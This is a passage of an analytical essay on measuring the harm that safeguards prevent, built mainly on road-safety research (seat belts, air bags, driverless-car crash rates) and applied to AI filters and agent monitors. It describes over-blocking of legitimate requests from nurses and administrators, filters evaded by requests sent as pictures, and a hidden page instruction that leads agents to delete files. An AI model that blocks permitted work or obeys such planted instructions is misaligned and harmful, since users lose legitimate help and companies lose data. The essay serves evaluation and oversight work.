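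They also suggest making cautious assumptions. As with replays, an assumption that is cautious about the remaining risk can exaggerate the harm prevented. If the company in the example doubles its estimate of the number of attempts as a precaution, the expected harm with the protected assistant rises from $10 million to $20 million, but the estimated harm prevented also doubles, from $30 million to $60 million. A company could use the same assumption to make its safety case more cautious and to advertise a larger benefit from its safeguards.

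### Are the numbers just guesses?

Critics object that experts make up the most important inputs, and that multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks measured. The most detailed published attempt gives them some support. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, the nonprofit that led the work, first estimated the yearly damage from each kind of attack with little or no AI, using case studies and reports on known attackers. It then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage.

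For one of the nine models, nine security experts made these estimates in a Delphi study, in which people give numbers separately, discuss their differences, and then give new numbers. The researchers showed the experts how well an AI system did on standard hacking tests and asked what that implied for real attacks. For the other models, the researchers relied mainly on language models role-playing experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

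The results suggest that AI available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. No single factor explained the increase, so a company that looks only at whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss much of it. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and these quantities are the inputs that matter most in the network example. The experts also disagreed more about AI systems that could pass harder tests, which are the tests that matter most for future models.

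The language models gave probabilities close to the human ones but often predicted smaller increases in quantities. Their ranges were also narrower, which isn't evidence that their estimates were better. Murray and colleagues don't yet recommend using their exact numbers to make decisions.

Supporters of this view reply to the critics that companies already rely on guesses, and that stating a number at least lets experts see exactly where they disagree. A company's claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong, but if the company predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the yearly figures stay flat, people can go back through the model and look for the mistake.

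This reply works well for some of the inputs. Researchers can estimate the chance of success in a trial, and a red team can measure how much effort a safeguard adds. The reply is weaker for the number of people who would try. Police records and company logs can help with common crimes such as fraud, but there are so few recorded biological attacks that they mainly set an upper limit. Experts may agree on a number only because they have read the same reports.

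The total is therefore much less trustworthy than the comparisons, and a company that publishes it should also publish the range for every input. A critic who thinks there are a tenth as many attackers can then divide the total by ten, and both sides can move on to discussing the evidence about attackers.

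## The fifth view: do not make prevented harm the headline number

People who hold the fifth view usually agree that safeguards prevent harm, but they doubt anyone can measure the total well. They also think advertising that total draws attention away from problems a company could find and fix.

The most developed version of this argument is about driverless cars. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to the industry's usual claim that its cars are safe enough if they reduce deaths overall. They agree that the cars should do less harm than human drivers, but treat this as one of six requirements. The others include not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving in ways that would count as negligent in a human.

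### Too few deaths to count

When Koopman and Widen wrote, there was about one death for every 74 million miles driven in the United States, and driverless taxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. At that rate, average human drivers would have a 96% chance of covering three million miles without a death. A fleet twice as dangerous would have a 92% chance, so we can't tell the two apart from a clean record of that length. Companies have driven much further since, but Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that none yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths.

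Minor crashes are more common than fatal ones, and companies can use them to predict deaths. But these predictions may fail if many cars go wrong at once. Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so a faulty update could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdraws it. AI filters have a similar weakness. A trick that defeats one copy of a filter will probably defeat them all, so two quiet years are weak evidence about what happens after somebody publishes such a trick.

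Choosing a fair comparison is also hard. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A fleet that kept to the safest roads could therefore look much safer than the average driver without driving any better.

A good total can also hide a harmful product. Suppose a carmaker adds automatic braking and self-steering at the same time. The brakes prevent many crashes and the self-steering causes a few, so the car's overall record improves. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Goodall's estimate that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off, although their cars still did much better than the average American car. An AI company could similarly release a more dangerous model with a better filter and report that incidents had fallen.

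### Did safety measures save millions of lives?

Even when many deaths are recorded, experts can disagree widely about how many others were prevented. Robertson (2018), in *Road death trend in the United States*, estimates that regulations, state laws and other efforts prevented 5.8 million American road deaths from 1968 to 2015. He examined how well factors such as weather, age and vehicle mix predicted road deaths in 1961, before most of these measures existed. He then used those relationships to predict deaths in later years and compared his predictions with the actual numbers.

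About 2.1 million people died over those 48 years, an average of 44,000 a year. Robertson's estimate implies that about 165,000 a year would have died otherwise. Jensen (2018), in *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*, reports that Robertson's estimate is almost ten times an earlier government estimate for a similar period. Charles Farmer, the vice president for research at IIHS, told Jensen that Robertson makes too many assumptions over too long a period.

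Part of the gap arises because Kahane's total of 613,501 lives covers only vehicle technology, while Robertson's estimate also includes drunk-driving laws and better roads. But the choice of default probably matters more. Kahane works backwards from the deaths that happened, while Robertson assumes 1961 patterns would have continued for more than half a century.

*Evans Responds* (2004) shows how much depends on that kind of assumption. Deaths per mile fell by 72% from 1966 to 2001, but they had already fallen by 75% from 1921 to 1956, before federal vehicle regulation. For every 100 people who would have died in 2001 at the 1966 rate, 28 did. If the default is the 1966 rate, safety measures and everything else that changed prevented 72 deaths. If the default is another 75% fall, only 25 people would have died, and the measures appear to have caused three deaths. Neither default is very plausible.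 The death rate would probably have kept falling without new measures, but the earlier decline may have relied on improvements that nobody could repeat.

Evans also thinks that American policy has done worse than policy elsewhere. *Traffic Fatality Reductions* compares how far road deaths had fallen from their peak in 26 countries by 2011. The decline was 41% in the United States, less than in any of the others, and 81% in the Netherlands. If the United States had matched the Dutch decline, about 22,000 fewer Americans would have died that year. In an accompanying editorial, Evans argues that NHTSA's net effect has been to increase road deaths, because its focus on vehicles distracts from driver behaviour, which matters far more.

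The comparison is good evidence that the United States could have done better, but weaker evidence that NHTSA made things worse. The agency's vehicle standards could have saved many lives while the country neglected speeding. It is also unclear how much of the other countries' success came from their policies. The National Academies' *Achieving Traffic Safety Goals in the United States* could not fully verify most of what foreign safety agencies said about the effects of their programmes.

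Robertson and Evans could both be partly right, since Robertson compares American policy with having no such measures and Evans compares it with better policy. Readers can't tell from a headline such as "millions of lives saved" which comparison was used.

### The harm that safeguards do

Koopman imagines a world where driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. A company could truthfully advertise 30,000 lives saved a year. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but he uses the example to show that people care about who is harmed and how, as well as the number of victims.

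Early air bags had a milder version of this problem. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) gives both the lives that air bags had saved and the deaths they had caused by the start of 2009:

| | Estimated lives saved | Confirmed deaths caused |
|---|---|---|
| Driver air bags | 23,127 | 100 |
| Front passenger air bags | 5,117 | 196 |
| Total | 28,244 | 296 |

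NHTSA calls the first total a gross figure. Subtracting the deaths the bags caused would lower it by only 1%, so even a net figure would have given little reason to change the bags. But 191 of the 296 people killed were children, and passenger bags caused one death for every 26 lives they saved, while driver bags caused one for every 231.

NHTSA found the problem by investigating deaths one at a time. Its *Special Crash Investigations* describes how the agency confirmed the first death caused by an air bag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. The people most at risk were too close to the bag when it inflated, including infants in rear-facing seats, short drivers who sat near the wheel, and unbelted children thrown forward by hard braking.

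In 1997 the agency allowed carmakers to certify air bags with a different test, which made it easier to fit less powerful ones. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* reports that children aged 12 or under in the front seat had a 45% lower risk of death in frontal crashes with the new bags than with the old ones, and that deaths caused by air bags in low-speed crashes fell by 83%. A further rule in 2000 required bags that were less dangerous to children and small adults, starting with 2003 models.

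Parents changed their behaviour too. In 1996, 78% thought it was safe for a child of eight or under to sit in front of an air bag, but by 2002 only 18% did. Confirmed deaths fell from 52 in 1997 to one in 2008.

The two columns in the table also rest on very different evidence. The lives saved are estimated statistically from the bags' effectiveness, while the deaths are individual cases that investigators examined. NHTSA believes its files contain nearly every air bag death in minor and moderate crashes, but in severe crashes it is much harder to tell whether the bag killed someone who would otherwise have lived.

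Needless braking is harder to count as a harm, because the driver behind is usually legally at fault for the crash. Koopman and Widen describe an imaginary driverless fleet that gets hit from behind twice as often as human drivers do, without ever being legally at fault. They want companies to report all crashes, not just the ones their cars caused. Automatic braking in ordinary cars could have the same problem if it stops the car for something that isn't there.

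AI filters do harm when they block legitimate requests. For example, a nurse might ask how much of a painkiller is fatal, or a system administrator might ask how attackers exploit a flaw in her company's server. If a refusal delays the server's repair by a day and someone breaks in, the filter has contributed to the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, but the log will record only a blocked question about hacking.

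Tests with safe prompts, like the guardrail test described earlier, measure how often a filter interferes, but not what happens to people afterwards. Nurses and security staff have more reason than most to ask questions that sound dangerous, so the filter probably harms them more. A company that doesn't measure this harm can't subtract it from the harm prevented, so the figure it publishes will be gross.

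### Who produces the number

A company can make its total for prevented harm much larger without falsifying anything, because it chooses the default, the inputs and the incidents to include. Koopman complains that driverless car companies discount crashes they can blame on others. An AI company could likewise leave out incidents where a user tricked its model.

Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. Evans warns that the government agencies responsible for reducing road deaths often collect and analyse the data on those deaths. He prefers the Dutch arrangement, in which the government funds an independent scientific institute that gives advice whether or not it is asked.

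### What to publish instead

In *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, propose relying more on signals that appear before anyone gets hurt. Uber, which was developing driverless cars, requested and helped pay for the study, so this proposal also has a link to the industry.

The study calls crashes, injuries and deaths lagging measures, because they record harm that has already happened. Leading measures record events that tend to come before harm and happen more often. It considers three:

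- Infractions, such as failing to give way or running a red light.
- Disengagements, when a safety driver has to take over from the software.
- Roadmanship, meaning how well the car avoids creating hazards and responds to other people's. One way to measure it is to count how often the car and other road users come closer than a set safe distance.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues say a measure should be valid, reliable, practical to collect and hard to manipulate. Disengagement counts are easy to manipulate, because safety drivers who know that a low count looks good may wait too long to take over. Until there are enough crashes for useful statistics, the researchers would study each crash individually, much as NHTSA did with air bag deaths.

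An AI company could publish similar measures for a filter:

| Measure | What the company reports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all exchanges that the filter checks | The filter may read the text but miss a picture |
| Failures that got through | Harmful answers in a random sample of unblocked exchanges | Reviewers may not recognise some of them |
| Time to detection | Typical time from a harmful answer to its discovery | Answers that nobody discovers are left out |
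| False alarms | Share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks | A weaker filter would also improve this figure |

None of these requires the company to know what a user would have done with an answer. They could also reveal problems that a total would not show. For example, a regular check of coverage might have found much sooner that Anthropic's weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms, as long as the check didn't rely on the filters' own logs.

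Publishing the measures together makes them harder to manipulate. If a company weakens its filter to reduce false alarms, the filter should miss more harmful requests. Outsiders can also check some of the figures, for example by sending the filter harmless medical questions and counting how many it blocks.

Leading measures may not predict harm. Human drivers with more infractions go on to have more crashes, but Fraade-Blanar and colleagues caution that this may not be true of software. An AI company could halve its time to detection and still prevent almost no harm if the damage usually happens within minutes. To find out whether a measure predicts harm, researchers would eventually have to compare it with harm, which brings back the problem of counting rare events.

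### Choosing a filter still takes an estimate

Koopman would set a minimum standard for each measure and require a product to meet all of them, so that a good result on one couldn't excuse a bad result on another. People who favour estimating prevented harm reply that somebody still has to choose the standards. Suppose one setting of a filter blocks 1% of legitimate requests and misses 10% of harmful ones, while a stricter setting blocks 3% and misses 5%. Even if the company measures all four rates perfectly, it can't tell which setting is better without knowing how much harm the extra catches prevent and how much trouble the extra false alarms cause.

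Even a very wide estimate can be enough to decide whether to keep a safeguard. In the invented example of a filter against network break-ins, the harm prevented had a 90% chance of being between about $160,000 and $64 million a year. If false alarms cost users $100,000 a year, the company should keep the filter even if the true figure is at the bottom of that range. If they cost $100 million a year, it should probably remove the filter or make it less strict.

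The decision is harder if false alarms cost $5 million, which is more than the central estimate of prevented harm ($3.2 million) but much less than the average ($17 million). The filter would probably cost more than it saves, but it could still be worth keeping as insurance against a few very bad outcomes. The company would be relying heavily on its guess about those outcomes, and users who put up with the false alarms would have good reason to ask what that guess was.

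## Whether the records contain the cases where the safeguard worked

To compare outcomes with and without a safeguard, researchers need records of cases where the safeguard worked, not just cases where it failed. Often they have only the failures, because police and companies mostly open a file when something goes wrong. If the safeguard prevents the harm, there may be no file.

Records may leave out cases where the safeguard worked. People who favour comparing outcomes think researchers can fix this by choosing carefully which records to use. People who favour holdouts would rather decide which cases to follow before anyone knows how they end. Replays start from the safeguard's firings, so they leave out the cases it missed instead. Road safety researchers have studied these problems for decades and found that some of the errors make estimates too high while others make them too low.

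### A saved life can delete its own record

The US census of fatal crashes includes a crash only if somebody died. *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* (Levitt and Porter, 1999) reports that almost 90% of these crashes killed exactly one person. If a belt had saved that person, the crash would not be in the census, and nobody would have counted it as a success for belts.

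Suppose two cars collide, each with only a driver inside. An unbelted driver has a 20% chance of dying and a belted driver has a 10% chance, so belts are 50% effective. The other driver never wears a belt, and each driver's survival is independent of the other's. Here is what happens in 1,000 crashes of each kind:

| | Driver unbelted | Driver belted |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Driver dies | 200 | 100 |
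| Crashes in the census (either driver dies) | 360 | 280 |
| Share of drivers in the census who died | 55.6% | 35.7% |
| Crashes in which the other driver died | 200 | 200 |
| Driver also died in those crashes | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) |

In this example, belts save 100 drivers. In 80 of those crashes the other driver also survives, so the crash is left out of the census because nobody died. Only 20 of the saved drivers remain in it. An analyst who compares the death rates in the census, 35.7% for belted drivers and 55.6% for unbelted drivers, will conclude that belts are 36% effective. The error is larger for crashes that involve only one person. Everyone in the census who crashed alone died, belted or not, so belts would seem to have no effect.

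Levitt and Porter solve this problem by keeping only the crashes in which someone in the other vehicle died. The census includes those crashes whether or not the driver under study died. In the example, this leaves 200 crashes of each kind and gives the correct answer of 50%.

The real data show the same pattern. In crashes recorded from 1994 to 1997, the share of people killed falls from 100% when one person was involved to 27% when five were. Among only the crashes that killed someone in a different vehicle, the share stays at about 7% for any number of people from two to five, so crashes with more people aren't simply milder.

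Levitt and Porter applied their method to people in the front seats of fairly new vehicles in two-vehicle crashes. It cut their sample from about 40,000 people to about 20,000. They also adjusted for age, sex, vehicle weight, driving records, time of day and other differences. These are their estimates for cars:

| Device and type of crash | All recorded crashes | Only crashes that killed someone in the other vehicle |
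|---|---|---|
| Belts, direct frontal | 33% | 50% |
| Belts, partly frontal | 28% | 59% |
| Belts, not frontal | 21% | 70% |
| Air bags, direct frontal | 18% | 16% |

Across all the vehicles and crashes, they estimated that seat belts prevented about 60% of deaths, when most researchers accepted 45% to 50%. They estimated that air bags prevented 16% of deaths in direct frontal crashes and 9% overall, while earlier studies had found 20% to 35% in frontal crashes.

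The earlier air bag studies used deaths in non-frontal crashes as a control, on the same principle as quasi-induced exposure. Levitt and Porter object that people with air bags tended to be careful drivers, who are more likely to be hit than to hit someone else. In their data, the ratio of frontal to non-frontal crashes was 72% lower for sober drivers than for drunk ones. Cars with air bags would therefore have had relatively few frontal deaths even without the bags. Levitt and Porter got 42% when they applied the older method to their own data, so the gap comes from the method, not the crashes they studied.

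Their own method assumes that belted and unbelted people had equally severe crashes, once the analyst has adjusted for the differences in the records. It also gives no direct estimate for single-vehicle crashes.

Double-pair comparison counts only deaths, so survivors missing from the records can't explain why Levitt and Porter's figure for seat belts is higher than the double-pair estimates NHTSA relies on. A more likely explanation is that Levitt and Porter's data come from the years after states passed belt laws.

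### Survivors who said they were wearing a belt

Belt laws gave unbelted drivers who walked away from a crash a reason to tell the police they had been wearing a belt. Drivers who die can't make that claim, and they may still be in their seats when the police arrive.

Kahane gives an example of how misreported belt use can distort the estimate. Of 100 unbelted drivers, 20 die, and of 100 belted drivers, 10 die. If a quarter of the 80 unbelted survivors claim to have worn a belt, the death rate appears to be 20 in 80 (25%) for unbelted drivers and 10 in 120 (8.3%) for belted ones, so belts seem 67% effective instead of 50%. If the police instead misrecorded a quarter of all the unbelted drivers, dead or alive, as belted, the error would go the other way and belts would seem only 40% effective.

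By 1986, nine of the ten most populous states had seat belt laws. Double-pair comparison puts the effectiveness of belts for front-seat occupants at 48% from 1977 to 1985 and 62% from 1986 to 1999. The estimate rose almost at once and then levelled off. Better belts can't explain the rise, because the estimate for cars built between 1975 and 1979 also rose, from 48% to 63%.

NHTSA concluded that the earlier figure was about right and used the two to calculate a correction factor:

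factor = (100 − 47.81) / (100 − 61.89) = 1.369

true effectiveness = 100 − 1.369 × (100 − apparent effectiveness)

The correction turns an apparent 62% back into 48%, and would turn Levitt and Porter's 60% into 45%. NHTSA designed the correction for double-pair comparison, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that false reports could explain why their figure for belts is so high.

The factor is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.26 because few belted people died in the years before the laws, and it depends on the assumption that false reports caused the whole increase. Kahane could test that assumption more directly with event data recorders in cars, which store whether the driver's belt was buckled at the moment of a crash.

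He collected 7,786 crashes from 2002 to 2015 for which he could compare a recorder's data with a trained crash investigator's judgement. For 7,033 of them, he also knew what the police had written. The police and the recorder disagreed about 1,651 drivers. For 1,561 of these drivers, the police recorded a fastened belt but the recorder showed an open buckle; the reverse happened 90 times. Most of the 1,561 drivers had minor injuries or none.

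These errors greatly change the apparent effect of belts on moderate and worse injuries:

| Source for belt use | Unbelted drivers injured | Belted drivers injured | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | 28.1% | 7.6% | 73% |
| Event data recorders | 11.6% | 7.2% | 38% |

The rate for belted drivers barely changes. Nearly all the difference comes from returning uninjured people to the unbelted group, which makes going without a belt look less dangerous.

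The investigators made similar mistakes until they learned to rely on the recorders. They disagreed with the recorders about roughly 20% of drivers from 2002 to 2005, but only 1% or 2% after training in 2010. In cars whose recorders they read, the apparent reduction in injuries fell from 63% in 2002–2008 to 32% in 2009–2015. In other cars it stayed at about 75%.

Recorder data can be wrong too. Recorders don't detect whether someone has buckled the belt behind their back, and some early models stored "unbuckled" if the crash cut the power. Kahane could match only 411 cases to the census of fatal crashes, and thinks he would need about ten times as many for a new estimate of the effect on deaths. The check is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of NHTSA's correction than for its size, and the agency still uses 45% for cars.

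### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Comparing the two sets of records directly would make driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are.

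Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to correct this by reading the companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates from the 1,692 records left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, those with the automation switched off, and those that weren't really crashes, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car hadn't carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, together 22% of the 736.

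Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo alone. Its cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The result depends heavily on which crashes count:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 with nobody at the wheel | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
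| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row, counting the "maybe" cases against Waymo to be cautious. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%, which accounts for chance but not for mistakes in judging the reports.

They checked their judgements against signs in the companies' reports that police were involved. These signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. That adds up to about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted, although police may be more likely to come when a driverless car is involved. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 64% below the human one.

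The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Waymo reports a larger benefit in its own comparison. Over 271 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human rate allows for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that allowance, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

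The biggest disagreement is over San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS puts it at 1.27. Some of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* cites an estimate that human drivers would crash over 30% more often on Waymo's mix of San Francisco streets than they do on average across the county.

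Together these two adjustments roughly double the human rate, which leaves most of a fivefold gap unexplained. Much of the rest is probably because the teams used different areas. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, because mileage figures were readily available for it. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the surrounding area's, the 35% reduction is too low. But Waymo chose and calculated its own benchmark, so an independent recalculation for the city alone would help.

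Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was lower in both comparisons, by 90% against its own benchmark and by 76% against IIHS's, though the IIHS figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

Injury counts also make driverless cars look better at driving than they are, because some of the cars have nobody inside to get hurt. This was true of the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted. Sending an empty car does spare people from injury, but that reduction doesn't reflect how well the car drives. Empty cars could also add traffic, which would offset some of the benefit.

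### A checklist for fair comparisons

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, set out 15 recommendations for studies like these. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The group included researchers from Waymo, its then competitor Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. Several of the recommendations carry over to AI safeguards:

| Recommendation | Example from driving | Equivalent for an AI safeguard |
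|---|---|---|
| Count the same kind of event in both groups | Use crashes in which an air bag went off, since minor scrapes often go unreported | Use lost databases, since small errors often go unreported |
| Match the conditions | Leave out freeways if the driverless cars don't use them | Compare customers who give their agents similar tasks |
| Use the same units | A rate per vehicle is about 1.8 times a rate per crash, because most crashes involve several vehicles | Don't compare incidents per user with incidents per request |
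| Test other reasonable choices | See what happens without crashes that changed a car's speed by less than 1 mph | See what happens without incidents that a user fixed within a minute |
| Be careful about inferring severe harm from mild harm | Fewer scrapes may not mean fewer deaths | Fewer scam emails may not mean fewer weapons attempts |

Even an event that seems objective can be a misleading measure of severity. For example, a driverless car may need a tow after quite a gentle crash if a sensor breaks, while a person could have driven an ordinary car away. An AI company would have a similar problem if it counted restorations of customers' backups, because a monitor might restore one automatically after trivial damage.

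When analysts can't remove a bias, the checklist recommends showing how much it matters or choosing the assumption that makes the driverless cars look less safe. This should protect the public from a company's optimism. An AI company that chose its assumptions the same way would report a low estimate of the harm its safeguard had prevented. It should state that the estimate is deliberately low, because a low estimate could also lead someone to remove a safeguard that is worth keeping.

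### What AI logs leave out

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that account for exposure above incident reports and routine monitoring as evidence for comparisons. It adds that more data help only if they reduce uncertainty about the claim in question. An AI company can lack the records it needs even if it stores every conversation.

When a filter blocks a request, the request has no outcome to record, so a company's incident files can't contain the incidents that the filter stopped. If the filter runs on all of the company's traffic, it will have been on during every incident the company investigates, which could make the filter look useless to someone reading the files.

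Levitt and Porter's approach could help when one event reaches many users. Suppose someone hides an instruction to delete files on a popular web page, and AI agents at 401 companies read it. One company loses its files and traces the loss to the page. Investigators then check the logs of the other 400:

| | With a monitor | Without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose agents read the page | 200 | 200 |
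| Companies that lost files | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |

The monitor appears to have prevented 75% of the losses. If investigators had heard only from the 50 companies that lost files, they would not have known how many others had read the page without losing any. The investigators leave out the first company because its loss led them to the page. They also need to check that companies with monitors weren't more careful in other ways, such as giving their agents less access to files.

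Reviewers seldom read what the filter doesn't flag. Suppose a million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter flags 500 of them, which reviewers confirm. Users and journalists report ten of the 500 that the filter missed. If the company counts only the cases it knows about, it will conclude that the filter catches 500 out of 510, or 98%, when the true figure is 50%.

The company could find the mistake by reviewing a random sample of unflagged exchanges. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 50 harmful ones, which implies about 500 among all unflagged exchanges. People can't easily read 100,000 exchanges, but another model could search the sample first, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts. That model may miss the same disguised requests as the filter. To measure this, the company can secretly add harmful requests it wrote itself to the sample and count how many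 the model finds.

The records may be wrong about whether the safeguard was on. A study that counted Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges as protected would have repeated the error in the police reports. It would have moved many harmless, unprotected cases into the protected group, making the filters look better than they were.

The equivalent of an event data recorder would be an automatic log entry for each exchange, listing which safeguards ran and the version and threshold of each. The company should also send test requests through the system, because a log entry could have the same weakness as a buckle sensor. It might show that a text filter ran on an exchange but not that the harmful words were in a picture the filter couldn't read.

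A company that detects more of its incidents can report more harm than another company even when it causes less. For example, two companies' agents might each cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year, of which one company detects 80% and the other 20%. If the first company then installs a monitor that halves its incidents to 500, and its detection rate stays at 80%, it will report 400 incidents while the other reports 200. Detection could also distort a comparison within one company, because a new monitor often helps staff find incidents they would previously have missed, so the number of known incidents may rise even as the true number falls.

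**Investigators rarely trace harm outside the product to a conversation.** The effect on the estimate depends on which cases are missing. Suppose a filter cuts fraud from 2,000 cases to 1,000, and investigators connect one case in ten to an AI conversation, with or without the filter. They will find 200 cases without the filter and 100 with it. They can correctly conclude that the filter prevents half of the fraud, but they will count 100 prevented cases instead of 1,000.

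The percentage will also be wrong if investigators make the connection more often in one group. For example, a company might report people to the police when its filter flags them. If some of those people then commit fraud with another company's model, police will connect them to the first company more often than people no filter flagged. This will make the filter look less effective than it is.

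### A shared pool of records

A single company could fix some of these problems by itself, but outsiders would still have to trust its choices. Outsiders can do little without a company's cooperation, as research on driverless cars shows. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough for a person to report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. We can't tell from this whether Cruise crashed more often, because Cruise didn't publish the mileage needed to work out a rate.

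Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month, place and type of operation. They also want one record per crash, standard descriptions of damage, and a clear statement of whether a person or the software was driving just before impact. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, ask other companies to publish their mileage too. They recommend giving independent researchers access to the data and publishing benchmarks in advance, so that nobody can choose one after seeing the results.

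A pool for AI safeguards, run by an independent organisation as MITRE runs PARTS, could ask each company for:

- The number of users, requests and agent tasks each month, by product.
- The automatic record of which safeguards were running.
- A random sample of unflagged exchanges, without names, for the pool's own reviewers to judge by a single standard.
- Every incident above an agreed level of damage, whether or not a safeguard fired.

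The organisation running the pool could then look for matches in police records, insurance claims and hospital reports, without passing people's identities to the companies. It would publish its definitions and methods before calculating any results.

Pooling AI records would be harder than pooling car records. A conversation about suicide or crime is much more sensitive than a vehicle identification number, and removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote it. Requiring at least three companies in each category, as PARTS does, might not hide the companies' identities, because so few companies make the most capable AI models. Companies with poor records could also refuse to join, which would leave only the more careful companies in the pool. A legal requirement to report exposure and serious incidents would reduce that problem.

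The pool could start with agent monitors, whose results are the easiest to check. It could estimate a monitor's effectiveness from customers' reports of damage, from a random sample of sessions, and from incidents that investigators found without the monitor. If the three estimates were close, that would be good reason to trust comparisons of outcomes. If they differed as much as the 73% and 38% estimates for seat belts, companies should not advertise a total of harm prevented until someone had found out why.

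## Whether another safeguard would have stopped it anyway

A filter that blocks a harmful request prevents no harm if the model would have refused the request anyway. The filter's marginal contribution is the harm it stops that the other safeguards would have let through, which in this case is zero.

Suppose a company tests 100 harmful requests. The model alone refuses 70, the filter alone blocks 60, and together they stop 75. These figures determine how the requests divide up:

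| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would refuse | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Model would answer | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The filter checks requests before they reach the model, so it gets credit for all 60 blocks in its log. If the company switched the filter off, the model would refuse 55 of those requests, so the filter's marginal contribution is blocking the other five.

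Some methods deal with this overlap automatically. In a holdout, the model keeps refusing requests in both groups, so the difference between the groups is the filter's marginal contribution. A replay also measures it, as long as the company turns off only the filter. A model of the path to harm is easier to get wrong. The filter blocks 60% of requests when tested alone, but only five of the 30 requests the model would answer, or 17%, so an analyst who assumed that it removes 60% of the harm would overstate its effect.

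### Sharing the credit

The credit each safeguard gets depends on which one the company counts first:

| Counted first | Credit to the model | Credit to the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Filter | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Average of the two orders | 42.5 | 32.5 | 75 |

Kahane avoids counting one life twice by removing car safety devices in a fixed order, newest first. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a disease has several causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, only the remaining 10% is attributed to dust.

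One remedy is to average each cause's share over every possible order of the causes. Eide and Gefeller proposed this in 1995, according to *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020). Ten causes can come in about 3.6 million orders, so the 2020 paper suggests averaging over at least 1,000 random ones.

The average is a fair way to share credit between two teams, but it doesn't predict what happens if the company removes a safeguard. If it removed the filter, five more requests would get through, not 32.5. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* uses such averages to divide responsibility among barriers to challenging an algorithm's decision, but presents them "not as a causal claim".

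Marginal contributions can also mislead a company that uses them to decide whether to remove several safeguards at once. Two identical filters each have a marginal contribution of zero, because each blocks everything the other would block. A company that removed both for that reason would lose all the protection they gave.

### Counting blocks and refusals separately

Zhang and colleagues, who found that text filters miss requests sent as pictures, also show how to tell a filter's blocks from a model's refusals. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never sees the request. Researchers can count exact copies of that message, then have another model count the refusals among the remaining replies. The method works on replies they have already stored.

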